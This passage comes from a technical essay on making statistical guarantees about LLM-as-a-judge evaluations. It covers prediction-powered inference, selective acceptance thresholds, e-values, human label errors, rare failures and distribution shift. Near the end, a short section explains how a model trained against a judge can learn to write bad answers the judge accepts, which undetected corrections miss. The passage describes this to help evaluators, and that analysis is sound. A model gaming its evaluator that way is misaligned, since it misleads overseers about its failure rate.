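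Much of the gain on HotpotQA came from the second prompt rather than the evidence. When Badshah and colleagues ran a control that used the same second prompt without search results, the acceptance rate was 57%. In their other two controls without retrieval, the judge either gave only its first verdict or also reviewed it. Those two accepted at most 7%, a limit the paper incorrectly reports for all the controls without retrieval. At α = 10%, the second prompt without search results did better than the full method, accepting 9% compared with 4%.

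The guarantee also needs a correction, because the method searches all pairs of thresholds and keeps the pair that accepts the most items. With 1,000 calibration items, there can be up to a million pairs. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge this and give a valid version that divides δ by the number of pairs. For Qwen3-8B at α = 20%, the valid version lowers the acceptance rate.

| Questions | Search over all pairs | Corrected for the search |
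|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 100% | 93% |
| PopQA | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 74% | 30% |
| NQ-Open | 82% | 5% |

The correction is much too strict because neighbouring pairs accept nearly the same items. An evaluator could avoid most of the loss by listing perhaps twenty pairs in advance, from strict to lenient, and testing them in that order. She would then need no correction.

The results are also limited as evidence about human agreement. The labels treated as the truth came mainly from another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which compared each answer with a reference answer, and a 20% error rate is high for verdicts that someone wants to rely on. With the error limit set at 5%, the best combination of judge and questions accepted 21% of the answers, and most combinations accepted less than 5%.

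### Letting several judges vote

An evaluator can ask all the judges at once, rather than one after another, and accept a verdict only when most of them are confident in the same answer. But judges use different confidence scales. One model may rarely give its preferred answer a probability above 0.6, while another often goes above 0.7. A shared threshold of 0.7 would exclude almost all of the first judge's verdicts, and a threshold of 0.55 would include verdicts from the second that are close to guesses.

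*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives each judge its own threshold, measured as a distance above 0.5. The method first finds the threshold each judge would need on its own, then multiplies them all by the smallest common factor at which the majority vote satisfies the rule from *Conformal Risk Control*.

They tested this on 1,800 pairs of chatbot replies labelled by three annotators, with α = 10%. The hardest pairs came from MSC, a set of long social conversations. On those pairs, three different models accepted 46.2% when each had its own threshold and 36.4% when they shared one. But the best model alone, asked three times with different prompts, accepted 49.5%, so using different models brought no benefit on these conversations.

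The 10% limit applies to accepted errors as a share of all pairs, including undecided ones. When the best model voted three times on MSC, accepted errors made up 9.7% of all pairs. It decided only half of the pairs, so about one in five of its accepted verdicts was wrong. Voting still helped, since the same model was wrong on about 30% of its verdicts when asked once.

The proof has a gap like the one in SCOPE. The method sets the ratios between the thresholds using the calibration items but not the new item, so they are no longer interchangeable. With three judges there are only two ratios to fit, so the effect is probably small, and the evaluator could remove it by estimating the ratios on separate data.

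The evaluator has to calibrate the same voting rule that she will later use. Cheng and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which they calibrated each judge separately at a 10% limit and let the judges vote only afterwards. Accepted errors then made up 11.8% to 15.4% of all pairs, above the limit on all three kinds of dialogue.

### Leaving the rest to people

Neither of these 2026 studies tested the last step. Badshah and colleagues exclude the items that remain undecided, and Cheng and colleagues leave the design of human review open.

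Once the thresholds are fixed, the evaluator can count the items left for people by running the judges on all N items. This requires no human labels, because whether a judge accepts an item depends only on the judge's confidence. In the chatbot example, a single judge with a threshold of 0.85 would decline about 35% of the 2,000 answers, or 700. Including the 200 calibration answers, people would label 900 of the 2,200. If the guarantee holds, at most about 130 of the 1,300 accepted verdicts would be wrong, which is about 6% of all 2,200 answers.

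The workload is harder to predict before calibration, because a few human labels can move the threshold. If people had disagreed with two more of the verdicts between 0.85 and 0.90, the test would have stopped at 0.90 and left about 1,000 answers for people instead of 700. An evaluator who has to hire annotators in advance would be safer budgeting for a threshold one or two steps stricter than the one found in a pilot. The share left for people can be large. Judging by the 2024 experiments, out of 10,000 new items the cascade would have left people about 3,700 pairs from Chatbot Arena, 4,400 from TL;DR or 5,700 from Auto-J.

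If new answers keep arriving, the number sent to people each day also varies by chance. With 1,000 answers a day and a 35% chance that the judge declines each one, people would receive between about 320 and 380 on most days.

These items are also likely to take more work than average to label. Jung and colleagues collected labels from three to five people on each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs. An average of 90.2% of annotators chose the majority answer on the pairs the cascade accepted, compared with 81.5% on the pairs it declined. If each annotator independently had an 81.5% chance of matching the majority on every declined pair, a majority vote of three would match it about 91% of the time. So it may take three people to label a declined pair as reliably as one person labels an accepted pair, and the 700 chatbot answers could require 2,100 human labels.

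An evaluator who can't afford human labels for every declined answer should have people label a random sample of them. This gives an unbiased estimate of how many declined answers are failures, but those outside the sample still have no verdict.

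## What do the guarantees leave out when their assumptions hold?

Every method so far treats the human label as the truth, so its guarantee can hold even when the annotators are wrong. A valid interval estimates the rate at which these annotators would mark the answers as failing, and the selective guarantee limits how often they would disagree with the accepted verdicts.

### When the human labels contain errors

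Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, describe annotators' errors with the same formula as a judge's. Let θ* be the real failure rate, s the share of real failures that annotators catch, and a the share of good answers that they wrongly fail. On average they report a failure rate of

sθ* + a(1 − θ*).

Suppose human labelers catch 90% of failures and wrongly fail 5% of good answers. If a chatbot's true failure rate is 20%, they report 22%, which is close enough for most purposes. If the true rate is 1%, they report 5.9%, and most of the failures they report are good answers. PPI and PPI++ estimate the rate the human labelers would report, so extra labels narrow the interval around that rate without bringing it closer to the true one.

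An evaluator who knows s and a can correct the reported rate with the Rogan–Gladen formula, treating the annotators as the imperfect judge. In the chatbot example, this changes the PPI++ estimate from 0.210 to 0.188. But s and a have to be estimated from answers whose real status is known, for instance from a panel of experts. Estimating them from 100 real failures and 100 good answers widens the margin from ±0.044 to ±0.067. Even with unlimited ordinary labels, the margin would be ±0.043, because the annotators' error rates would still be uncertain. Choi and colleagues point out that if nobody knows those error rates, a single label per answer generally can't determine the real rate.

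### When several labels are defensible

Some questions have no single right label. A rater may think a blunt answer could reasonably be called either helpful or unhelpful, but most evaluations make raters pick one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, show that people and model judges can pick differently in such cases, which distorts the measured agreement between them.

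Suppose 10% of answers clearly fail and another 30% are borderline. If annotators pass all the borderline answers and the judge fails them all, PPI treats the 30-point difference as judge error and returns a failure rate of 10%. If the annotators had failed them all too, it would have returned 40%. Each interval would be valid for the annotators whose labels it used, but neither would show that 30% of the answers were borderline.

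Guerdan and colleagues compared two ways of selecting a judge on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. One required raters to pick a single label for each item, and the other let them mark every label they found reasonable. Judges selected the first way performed up to 31% worse than those selected the second way.

In an example from the first version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), which 2024 model is the better judge of toxic comments depends on an assumption that the labels can't test. The dataset combined the answers "not toxic" and "hard to say", so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how many of the raters who gave either answer would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the same decision as people on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. If 40% would have, the figures were 42% and 100%.

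The easiest remedy is to let raters choose an option such as "could go either way". The evaluator can then use PPI twice, once for clear failures and once for clear or arguable failures, and report both intervals. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

Disagreement between raters also makes "failure rate" ambiguous. Suppose 30% of raters would fail each answer and the other 70% would pass it. With one random rater per answer, PPI estimates a failure rate of 30%, which is the average share of raters who object. But the share of answers that most raters would fail is zero. Labeling each answer by the majority vote of three random raters would still give 21.6%. An evaluator should decide which quantity she wants before collecting labels, because one rating per answer can only estimate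 the average share of raters who object.

For single verdicts, rater disagreement also limits how often a judge can agree with the human label. If raters split 80 to 20 on every item, a judge that always gives the majority view agrees with a random rater 80% of the time, so no threshold could validly certify 90% agreement. If the human label were instead the majority vote of five raters, agreement would be 94%.

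### When people cannot assess the answer

More raters don't help if none of them can recognise a failure. Suppose a coding model writes 1,000 programs, of which 200 have a security flaw. Reviewers find 100 of the flaws, while the judge finds all 200 and raises no false alarms. On the calibration set, the judge appears to flag 10% of programs wrongly, so PPI subtracts 10 points from the judge's correct rate of 20% and returns 10%. In selective evaluation, the judge's warnings about flaws the reviewers missed count as disagreements and raise τ.

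If the judge misses the same 100 flaws as the reviewers, the two agree perfectly and both report 10%. Choi and colleagues show how to recover the judge's real error rates when the reviewers' error rates are known, but their method assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the reviewers' mistakes. That assumption is doubtful for subtle flaws, which are probably hard for both to catch.

The evaluator needs another way to establish the correct labels for at least part of the calibration set. She could run the programs, give experts much more time, or plant flaws and count how many the reviewers find. Planted flaws only show how well reviewers find real flaws of a similar kind.

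Preference votes have a related problem. Suppose voters like good answers but also give long answers a bonus. If every long answer were better by some amount and the bonus smaller by the same amount, the votes would look the same. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves this for model judges that compare answers in pairs. In 48 sets of real judge comparisons, every assumed size of the bonus fitted the data equally well, and 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. The algebra is the same for human votes.

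Xu and colleagues found a way to measure the bonus for length by showing the same content in a short and a long version. The two versions have the same quality by design, so a preference for the long one must come from its length. Without such pairs, the evaluator needs trusted labels to measure the bonus.

### Small groups and rare failures

A limit on the overall error rate allows much higher rates in small groups. Suppose an evaluator sets the limit, α, at 10% and accepts 1,000 verdicts, 900 on English answers and 100 on Swahili answers. If 5% of the English verdicts and 40% of the Swahili verdicts are wrong, there are 85 errors in total, or 8.5%. The guarantee holds, but it doesn't protect someone who relies on the Swahili verdicts.

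An evaluator can calibrate a separate threshold for each group. With five groups and an overall error level of 0.1, each gets a δ of 0.02. Certifying 90% agreement then takes at least 38 accepted items without a disagreement in each group, compared with 22 for a single test. A random sample of 200 contains only about ten items from a group that makes up 5% of the data, so people have to label more items from such groups. Small groups also make estimates of averages imprecise. Ten human labels with a failure rate of 20% give a margin of about ±25 points, and the normal approximation is poor in a sample that small. Separate calibration protects only the groups that the evaluator thought of.

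Rare failures are even harder. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 answers, a random sample of 200 answers contains 0.2 such answers on average. The sample has an 82% chance of containing none, a 16% chance of containing one, and less than a 2% chance of containing more.

A sample of 200 answers with no failures shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1.5%. To show that it is below 0.1%, people would have to label 2,995 independent, randomly chosen answers and find no failures. Xu and colleagues tested a check that decides whether to apply a bias correction, and it made no harmful decisions in 6,000 trials. They still put the upper bound on its error rate at 6%, about what 50 independent trials would give, whereas treating all 6,000 trials as independent would have given 0.05%.

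Weighting failures by their severity doesn't remove the problem. If dangerous advice counts as 1,000 ordinary failures, it adds an average loss of one per answer. But 82% of samples would contain no dangerous advice, so the observed loss from it and the estimated variance of that loss would both be zero.

The judge can help people find rare failures. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers are dangerous, and the judge flags 2,000 answers that include 90 of the dangerous ones. Among 100 random flagged answers, people would find about four or five dangerous ones. But they also have to check the 98,000 unflagged answers. If they label 100 of those and find nothing dangerous, the upper bound on the dangerous share is 3%, so up to about 2,900 of the unflagged answers could still be dangerous. With the judge, people need far fewer human labels to find examples, but showing that few remain takes almost as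 many as before, unless the evaluator has separate evidence that the judge rarely misses a dangerous answer.

### The verdicts that a judge accepts are not a random sample

Suppose a judge compares models A and B on 1,000 prompts, and 700 of its verdicts are confident enough to accept. If A wins 60% of those 700, its win rate on all 1,000 prompts may still be different, because a judge tends to be confident when one answer is clearly better, and A may win less often when the answers are close.

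If nobody checks the other 300 comparisons, A could have won anywhere from none to all of them, so its overall win rate could be anywhere from 42% to 72%, even if every accepted verdict is right. Choi and colleagues derive bounds of this kind for unchecked items in general. If people label the 300 and A wins 40% of them, A has 420 + 120 = 540 wins, so the true rate is 54%.

This still assumes that the accepted verdicts are right. At α = 10%, up to 70 of the 700 could be wrong. If all 70 errors favoured A, then A won 350 of those comparisons, and if they all favoured B, A won 490. Adding the 120 wins from the human labels puts A's overall win rate between 47% and 61%, so the selective guarantee can't show that A is better than B.

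An evaluator who wants the win rate therefore shouldn't filter the verdicts by confidence. She can apply PPI++ to all 1,000 comparisons, using human labels from a random sample of them. Confidence is still useful for grouping the items before sampling, as long as people also label some of the high-confidence items.

Choi and colleagues tested such groups on GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, where 80.5% of the answers matched the answer key. Dividing 200 labels among the groups in proportion to their size gave a typical error of 2.5 points, slightly better than the 2.8 points expected from a simple random sample. Dividing them equally gave a typical error of 4.6 points, because most of the answers were in a few groups. Both estimates were practically unbiased, although the models' stated confidence was often far too high.

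### Many claims from one calibration set

If an evaluator reports twenty independent 95% intervals, the chance that all of them contain their true values is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The thirteen models on the legal benchmark make 78 pairs, so even if all the models were equally good, an evaluator testing each pair at the 5% level would still find about four significant differences.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction. To have at least a 95% chance that all twenty intervals are right, the evaluator computes each one at the 99.75% level. The multiplier on the standard error rises from 1.96 to 3.02, so the intervals are 54% wider. Keeping the original width would take about 2.4 times as many labels. The correction is valid even if the intervals are likely to be wrong together because they share calibration data.

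Someone who screens many models may tolerate a few false findings if most are real. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of findings that are false, for example to 5%. It sorts the p-values of K tests from smallest to largest, finds the last position, k, at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/K, and counts the first k results as findings. The procedure is less strict than Bonferroni, but its standard proof requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way.

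Choosing a judge on the calibration set is also a form of multiple testing, and evaluators usually don't report how many judges they tried. Suppose ten judges each disagree with people on slightly more than 10% of the verdicts above a fixed threshold. At δ = 0.1, each still has up to a 10% chance of passing the test. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be up to 65%. Judges tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the real chance would be lower, but still above the promised 10%.

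The evaluator can divide δ by ten, which raises the minimum number of accepted items from 22 to 44, or she can choose the judge on one half of the calibration set and test it on the other. The second option works even if she has tried many prompts and lost count. When she is estimating an average, she should also fix the judge before looking at the corrected scores. Otherwise she could try five valid judges and report the one that makes her model look best.

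Reusing the human labels for a different model is also risky because the judge's error rates can differ between models, as they did on the biology questions. In Fiedler's simulations, a large enough difference made the shared correction worse than no correction.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Ordinary intervals also assume that the evaluator fixed the number of labels in advance. If she instead collects labels in ten equal batches, tests at the 5% level after each, and stops at the first significant result, she has about a 19% chance of finding a difference when none exists. If she kept adding batches indefinitely, she would eventually find one. The binomial test in selective evaluation has the same weakness if she keeps adding labels until a threshold passes.

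E-values let her look at the results as often as she likes. An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true, so a large value is evidence against the hypothesis. One can think of it as the winnings from a series of bets.

Suppose the evaluator wants to show that the chatbot's failure rate is below 28%. She starts with one dollar and bets against the hypothesis that the rate is 28% or more. After each human label, she multiplies her money by

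1 + b(0.28 − Y),

where b is the size of the bet. With b = 0.4, a good answer multiplies her money by 1.112 and a failure multiplies it by 0.712. If the failure rate is exactly 28%, the average factor is 0.72 × 1.112 + 0.28 × 0.712 = 1, so she can't expect to make a profit. If the rate is higher, she loses on average.

Under the hypothesis, the chance that her money ever reaches $20 is at most one in twenty, a result known as Ville's inequality. She can therefore check after every label and stop as soon as she has $20. In the chatbot example, she would end with about $30 if 40 of the 200 answers were failures, and just under $20 if 41 were. The test with a fixed sample of 200 allowed up to 45 failures, so the test that lets her stop at any time is stricter.

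The same idea gives an interval that is valid whenever she stops. She runs a separate series of bets against each possible failure rate and keeps the rates against which she has not yet made $20. With 95% probability, she never excludes the true rate, however often she looks.

### Prediction-powered e-values

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, add a predictor to these bets. In the evaluator's case, the predictor is the judge. Each item goes to a person with probability π, as in active inference. Write g(Y) for the factor that a bet pays on a human label and g(f) for what it would pay on the judge label. An item without a human label multiplies her money by g(f), and an item with one multiplies it by

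g(f) + [ g(Y) − g(f) ]/π.

The factor averages g(Y) over the random choice of items, however bad the judge is, so the result is still an e-value as long as no factor can be negative. A factor could be negative if π were small and a person contradicted the judge. To prevent this, π must be at least 1 minus the ratio of the smallest possible payout to the largest. For bets of 0.4, that minimum is 1 − 0.712/1.112, or about 0.36, so people would have to label more than a third of the answers.

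The evaluator can use fewer human labels if she makes smaller bets. With π = 0.1, she could bet up to about 0.10, but a single failure that the judge passed and a person caught would then leave her with only 2.8% of her money. The chatbot judge misses enough failures that bets of this size would usually shrink her money, even if the true failure rate were 20%. With bets of 0.05, she would typically reach $20 after about 1,300 answers, 130 of them labelled by people. Without the judge, she would need about 176 human labels to reach $20, using bets of 0.4.

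Like sequential active inference, this method lets an analyst retrain the judge and change the sampling rule as labels come in. Csillag and colleagues used it to estimate how common diabetes was from survey answers, with true diagnoses for about 1% of people. Their interval was narrower than the one from the diagnoses alone. It was also narrower than an ordinary prediction-powered inference (PPI) interval, probably because PPI had to set aside some labels to train the predictor. An interval from the predictions alone missed the true value.

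They also monitored the error rate of a model that classifies forest cover, with labels for about 0.5% of the data. When they gradually corrupted the data, the prediction-powered test raised the alarm much sooner than a test based on the labels alone. A test based on uncorrected predictions raised it even earlier, before the error rate had crossed the limit. Neither study used a language-model judge.

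*Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) builds e-values from sets of plausible labels instead of single predictions. These e-values lose little power if the sets are small and rarely omit the true label.

E-values also help when an evaluator makes many comparisons. A version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values remains valid however the tests depend on each other, so it suits comparisons of models that share a calibration set. With twenty models and a 5% limit on the expected share of false findings, the evaluator can accept one finding if its e-value is at least 400, two if both are at least 200, or five if all are at least 80.

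## Which guarantees fail when the data change?

All the guarantees so far require the calibration set to represent the items the evaluator makes a claim about. An evaluator who reuses last month's calibration set, or another model's, assumes that something has stayed the same. What must stay the same depends on the method, so a change that invalidates one estimate can leave another valid.

### Three kinds of shift

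Covariate shift is a change in the mix of items but not in how people would label any particular item. For example, a chatbot that mostly answered questions about recipes might start to get questions about tax, while people would still label any given answer the same way. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, give the example of a social media company that checks comments only from accounts with many followers. The share of problematic comments may then differ between the labelled comments, the unlabelled comments and the whole platform, so the company has to decide which share to estimate.

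Label shift is a change in the share of positive human labels while the items with a given label look the same as before. It can happen when a model improves and fails less often. It can also happen because, as Lee and colleagues note, evaluators often build a calibration set in advance to study the judge's mistakes, so the set may contain many more failures than the answers users see.

Judge-error shift is a change in the judge's errors on comparable items. Updating the judge or editing its prompt can cause it, and so can testing a new model. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that two models can answer identical prompts in different styles. If the judge scores long answers too highly and the new model writes longer ones, the same judge score corresponds to a lower human score than before.

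These kinds of change often occur together in practice. When a better model replaces an old one, failures become rarer, and the remaining ones may also be subtler and harder for the judge to catch.

### The bias of PPI

In this section, the judge's error means Y − f, the human label minus the judge label, which reverses the sign used earlier. PPI takes the judge's average on the target data and adds the judge's mean error on the calibration set. If μ is the label the judge gives on average to the target data, the PPI estimate averages

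μ + (mean error on the calibration data).

The true value, θ, is

μ + (mean error on the target data).

Subtracting the second from the first gives the bias:

(mean error on the calibration data) − (mean error on the target data).

Neither n nor N appears in this formula, so more labels of either kind only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

PPI's guarantee therefore holds under any change that leaves the judge's mean error the same. If the judge overstates the failure rate by eight percentage points on both recipe and tax questions, the mix of the two can change without breaking the guarantee. The judge can even become much less accurate, as long as its extra false alarms and extra missed failures cancel out. *Causal Judge Evaluation* proposes checking this by testing, for each new model, whether the calibrated judge's mean error is zero. If it isn't, the evaluator should recalibrate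 or make no claim about the model's absolute score.

For PPI++, the bias is the mean of Y − λf on the calibration data minus its mean on the target data. Tuning λ makes the estimate more precise when the data have not changed, but it does not protect against a shift and can increase the bias.

### When failures become rarer

Suppose a label of 1 means a failure. The judge catches 90% of failures (q₁ = 0.9) and clears 80% of good answers (q₀ = 0.8). Half of the answers in the calibration set are failures, so the judge marks

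0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55%

of them as failures, and its mean error is −5 points. The developer then improves the model until only 10% of its answers fail. If the judge's error rates stay the same, it now marks

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 27%.

PPI still subtracts 5 points and returns 22%, more than twice the true rate. The judge now overstates the rate by 17 points on average, because the new data contain many more good answers for it to fail by mistake. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which uses only the judge's two error rates, returns (0.27 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7 = 10%, the true rate.

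PPI++ does worse than PPI here. With plentiful judge labels, its best λ on the calibration set is 0.71, so its estimate is 0.50 + 0.71 × (0.27 − 0.55), or about 30%. In general, when only the share of failures changes, the PPI++ estimate moves by λJ times the true change, where J is q₀ + q₁ − 1. With the best λ and plentiful judge labels, λJ equals ρ², the squared correlation between the human and judge labels on the calibration set. Here ρ² is about 0.49, so the PPI++ estimate falls by about half of the true 40-point fall. The plain PPI estimate falls by a fraction J of it, or 70%.

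Rogan–Gladen captures the whole change because it is the same as PPI++ with λ set to 1/J. But with 200 calibration items, its 95% margin would be about ±10 points, compared with ±5 for PPI. PPI's narrower interval would exclude the true rate.

Lee and colleagues demonstrate the same problem in a simulation with q₀ = 0.7 and q₁ = 0.9. They held the true accuracy on the target data at 50% and varied the accuracy in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased, but PPI did not. According to the formula, PPI's bias is ten percentage points at either end of that range.

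### When the judge's errors change

Rogan–Gladen fails when q₁ or q₀ changes. Suppose half of the answers are still failures, but the new model's style leads the judge to clear only 70% of good answers instead of 80%. The judge now marks 60% of answers as failures, five points more than before. Rogan–Gladen divides those five points by J and estimates a failure rate of 57%, while PPI estimates 55%. The table compares this case with the previous one, again assuming plentiful judge labels.

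| Method | λ | What has to stay the same | Estimate if failures fall to 10% | Estimate if q₀ falls to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | Failure rate | 50% | 50% |
| PPI++ | 0.71 | Failure rate among items with the same judge label | 30% | 54% |
| PPI | 1 | Judge's mean error | 22% | 55% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.43 | q₁ and q₀ | 10% | 57% |
| True failure rate | | | 10% | 50% |

The order reverses because a larger λ makes the estimate follow the judge's labels more closely. This helps when the labels shift because the answers have changed, but hurts when they shift because the judge has changed.

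The judge's labels alone can't tell the evaluator which kind of change has occurred. Suppose 27% of a chatbot's answers carry a failure mark from the judge, and the evaluator deliberately had people label more of those. They labelled 110 marked answers, of which 90 were failures, and 90 unmarked ones, of which 10 were failures. These 200 labels give the same q₁, q₀ and failure rate as the calibration set in the example. But now the true failure rate is

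0.27 × 90/110 + 0.73 × 10/90 = 30%.

PPI++ is right this time, and Rogan–Gladen's estimate of 10% is far off. To choose between the two estimates, the evaluator needs either to know how the calibration set was collected or to have some human labels from the target data.

Covariate shift can also break Rogan–Gladen, because q₁ and q₀ are averages over a mix of items. If the judge is right on 95% of easy items and 75% of hard ones, whatever the human label, both rates are 0.91 when a fifth of the items are hard and 0.85 when half are. The rates can therefore change with the answers even if the judge and prompt stay the same, although Lee and colleagues argue that the rates should hold because evaluators usually keep both.

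### Measured changes in judge error

On Fiedler's biology questions, for example, the judge, Mistral Large, overrated Qwen 2.5 7B and underrated Gemma 3 12B. An evaluator who used Qwen's calibration set to correct Gemma's score with PPI would estimate Gemma's accuracy at about 59%, when it was actually 76.6%.

A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, had the same difficulty, with a J of 0.53 on Qwen's answers but only 0.18 on Gemma 3's. On the mathematics questions, its J was 0.67 for Qwen and 0.64 for Gemma 3, so there was little or no shift between the two models in that subject.

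Chen and colleagues found signs of similar changes in Chatbot Arena comparisons of Claude Opus 4 with three other models. When users preferred the other model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with them 74% of the time if that model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, 50% if it was Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% if it was Qwen3-235B. Each figure comes from only about 20 to 27 votes, so chance may explain much of the difference.

Changing the judge also had a large effect. When users preferred Gemini 2.5 Flash to Claude, GPT-5.2 agreed only 47% of the time. If these rough rates were exact, an evaluator who calibrated with GPT-4o-mini and then graded the target data with GPT-5.2 would get a PPI win rate for Claude of about 64%, instead of the true 52%. After an announced update, the evaluator can avoid this error by running the new judge on the old calibration items, but they may not know to do so if the provider changes the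 model without telling users.

Editing the judge's prompt can cause an equally large shift. Suppose an evaluator calibrated the judge from Ahmad et al. with two accepting and two rejecting worked examples in its prompt, and a colleague later switched to the set with three accepting examples. The table shows the estimates PPI would then give on two sets of video questions.

| Questions | Human acceptance rate | Judge, balanced examples | Judge, mostly accepting examples | PPI after the switch |
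|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 56.5% | 55.5% | 86.0% | 87.0% |
| MSVD-QA | 63.5% | 61.5% | 83.0% | 85.0% |

On NExT-QA, Rogan–Gladen would return an impossible 237%, because J was only 0.17 with the balanced examples. The evaluator would notice that error, whereas 87% looks plausible. Switching to mostly rejecting examples would have made PPI's estimate wrong by only 2.5 points on either set. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a prompt edit is harmless, or infer the size of its effect from the size of the edit.

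### Answers chosen to please the judge

Developers also use judges to improve their models, which can change the judge's errors on the resulting answers. For example, a developer might use the earlier judge, with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.8, on a model that fails half the time, generating ten answers to each prompt and showing the user one that the judge clears. If the ten answers fail independently, the judge will almost always clear at least one, so it will flag almost none of the answers shown to users. But people would still label about 11% of those answers as failures.

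PPI would estimate a failure rate of about −5%, and Rogan–Gladen about −29%. Most evaluators would report either as zero. PPI++ would give the correct rate, because choosing answers by the judge's verdict alone doesn't change how often people find failures among the answers the judge passes.

Training a model against the judge is more dangerous, because the model may learn to write bad answers that the judge accepts. If the share of failures among cleared answers rose from 11% to 30%, the judge would still report almost no failures and PPI++ would still return 11%. None of the corrections would detect this without human labels on the new answers.

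### Sampling and testing over time

Active inference avoids these problems for the data it samples from, because people label items from the target data itself. This protection does not extend to next month's answers or another model's.

E-values have a different weakness. In the earlier example, the evaluator bet against the hypothesis that the chatbot's failure rate was 28% or more. If the rate changes while she collects labels, winning the bet is evidence only that it was below 28% for some of the answers. If the chatbot did well in the first month but its failure rate rose above 28% in the second, her winnings from the first month might still be enough to declare success.

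### Why selective guarantees fail

A selective guarantee limits how often people disagree with the verdicts that the evaluator accepts, so it depends on the mix of accepted items. Suppose 80% of them are easy, with a disagreement rate of 5%, and 20% are hard, with a rate of 25%. Overall disagreement is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%.

With 2,000 accepted calibration items and 180 disagreements, the upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 9.9% at δ = 0.1, so the threshold passes for a limit of 10%. If the accepted items later become half easy and half hard, the disagreement rate rises to 15%, even though the judge and its accuracy on each kind of item haven't changed. The rate exceeds the limit once more than a quarter of the accepted items are hard.

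The error level, δ, covers the chance of an unlucky sample from the old mix of items, but not a change in the mix. A larger calibration set would only make the evaluator more certain about the old mix. Guarantees that hold on average over calibration sets also fail, because the new items are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. The acceptance rate may not reveal the change either. If the judge is equally confident on easy and hard items, it will accept the same share as before.

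The same change might not bias an estimate of an average. If false alarms and missed failures are equally common within both the easy and the hard items, the judge's mean error is zero for any mix, and PPI stays unbiased. But if all the disagreements are false alarms, the mean error goes from −9 to −15 points, and PPI overstates the failure rate by six points.

Label shift can have the opposite effect. Suppose the accepted verdicts are right on 90% of failures and 90% of good answers. If failures fall from 50% to 10% of the accepted items, people still agree with 90% of the verdicts, but a PPI estimate over those items would be eight points too high. The agreement guarantee would still be of little use to someone who acts on the judge's failure marks. The share of those marks that are right falls from 90% to 50%, because false alarms on the many good answers become as common as correctly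 marked failures.

### A test on unseen models

Jung and colleagues tested whether their guarantee would hold for models absent from the calibration set. They split their Chatbot Arena data into two parts with no evaluated models in common, calibrated the cascade on comparisons from one part and tested it on the other, repeating this for 1,000 random splits. The judges were the same GPT-4-era models as in their main experiments.

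| Target agreement | Average agreement | Acceptance rate | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 73.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 91.4% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 80.8% | 72.1% | 90.8% |
| 85% | 85.2% | 55.4% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 31.8% | 90.7% |

The cascade met each target in at least 90.7% of splits, slightly more than the 90% that δ = 0.1 guarantees when the data have not changed. However, at the 85% target it accepted 55.4% of verdicts, compared with 63.2% when the calibration and test data contained the same models. The 70% target does not test abstention, because the cascade accepted every verdict at that target.

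This is evidence that a new model doesn't automatically break the guarantee, but the shift was mild. Both parts came from one platform, with the same kinds of users, prompts and voting. Because the division was random, the unseen models were also likely to resemble the ones used for calibration. Evaluators more often face a model that is newer and stronger than any in the calibration set, and its developer may have trained it against a similar judge. The experiment also kept the judges and their prompts fixed, so it didn't test the effect of updating either.

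The figures warrant the same caution as the paper's main results, because average agreement exceeded each target of 75% or higher by less than one percentage point.

Judges have done worse in harder tests, although those tests did not test this guarantee. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) studied judges that decide whether an attack has made a model give a harmful answer. It reports that judges validated on one model's outputs did worse on other models' outputs, and that their accuracy varied with the subject of the answer.

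### Accuracy as a warning sign

Comparing the judge's accuracy on the old and new data can miss even a very large harmful shift. Suppose the judge is right on 85% of answers about both medicine and law, but all its errors on medicine are false alarms and all its errors on law are missed failures. It then overstates the failure rate by 15 points in medicine and understates it by 15 points in law. PPI calibrated on medicine would subtract 15 points from the judge's failure rate in law when it should add 15, so its estimate would be 30 points too low.

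Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this kind of warning on a related problem. They took formulas that turn a judge's raw score into a probability, fitted on labelled data from one domain, and applied them to another. Their 1,176 combinations covered thirteen judges, eight domains and answers from two models. The gap in accuracy between the domains was only weakly correlated with how badly the formula transferred (0.25, 95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and the correlation fell to 0.09 on the second model's answers.

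Two cases with the same gap could have opposite outcomes. However, Afrin and Shihab prove that, once the evaluator accounts for the change in the judge's average score, the gap sets a minimum for the formula's error in the new domain. The evaluator can therefore justify rejecting the old calibration if the gap is large enough, but can't conclude from a small gap that the calibration is safe to keep.

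## How can a guarantee be restored after the data change?

The safest remedy is to have people label a random sample of the new data, because this works whatever has changed. The cheaper remedies reuse the old human labels, so they must assume that something about the items, the judge or the annotators has stayed the same.

### Fresh human labels

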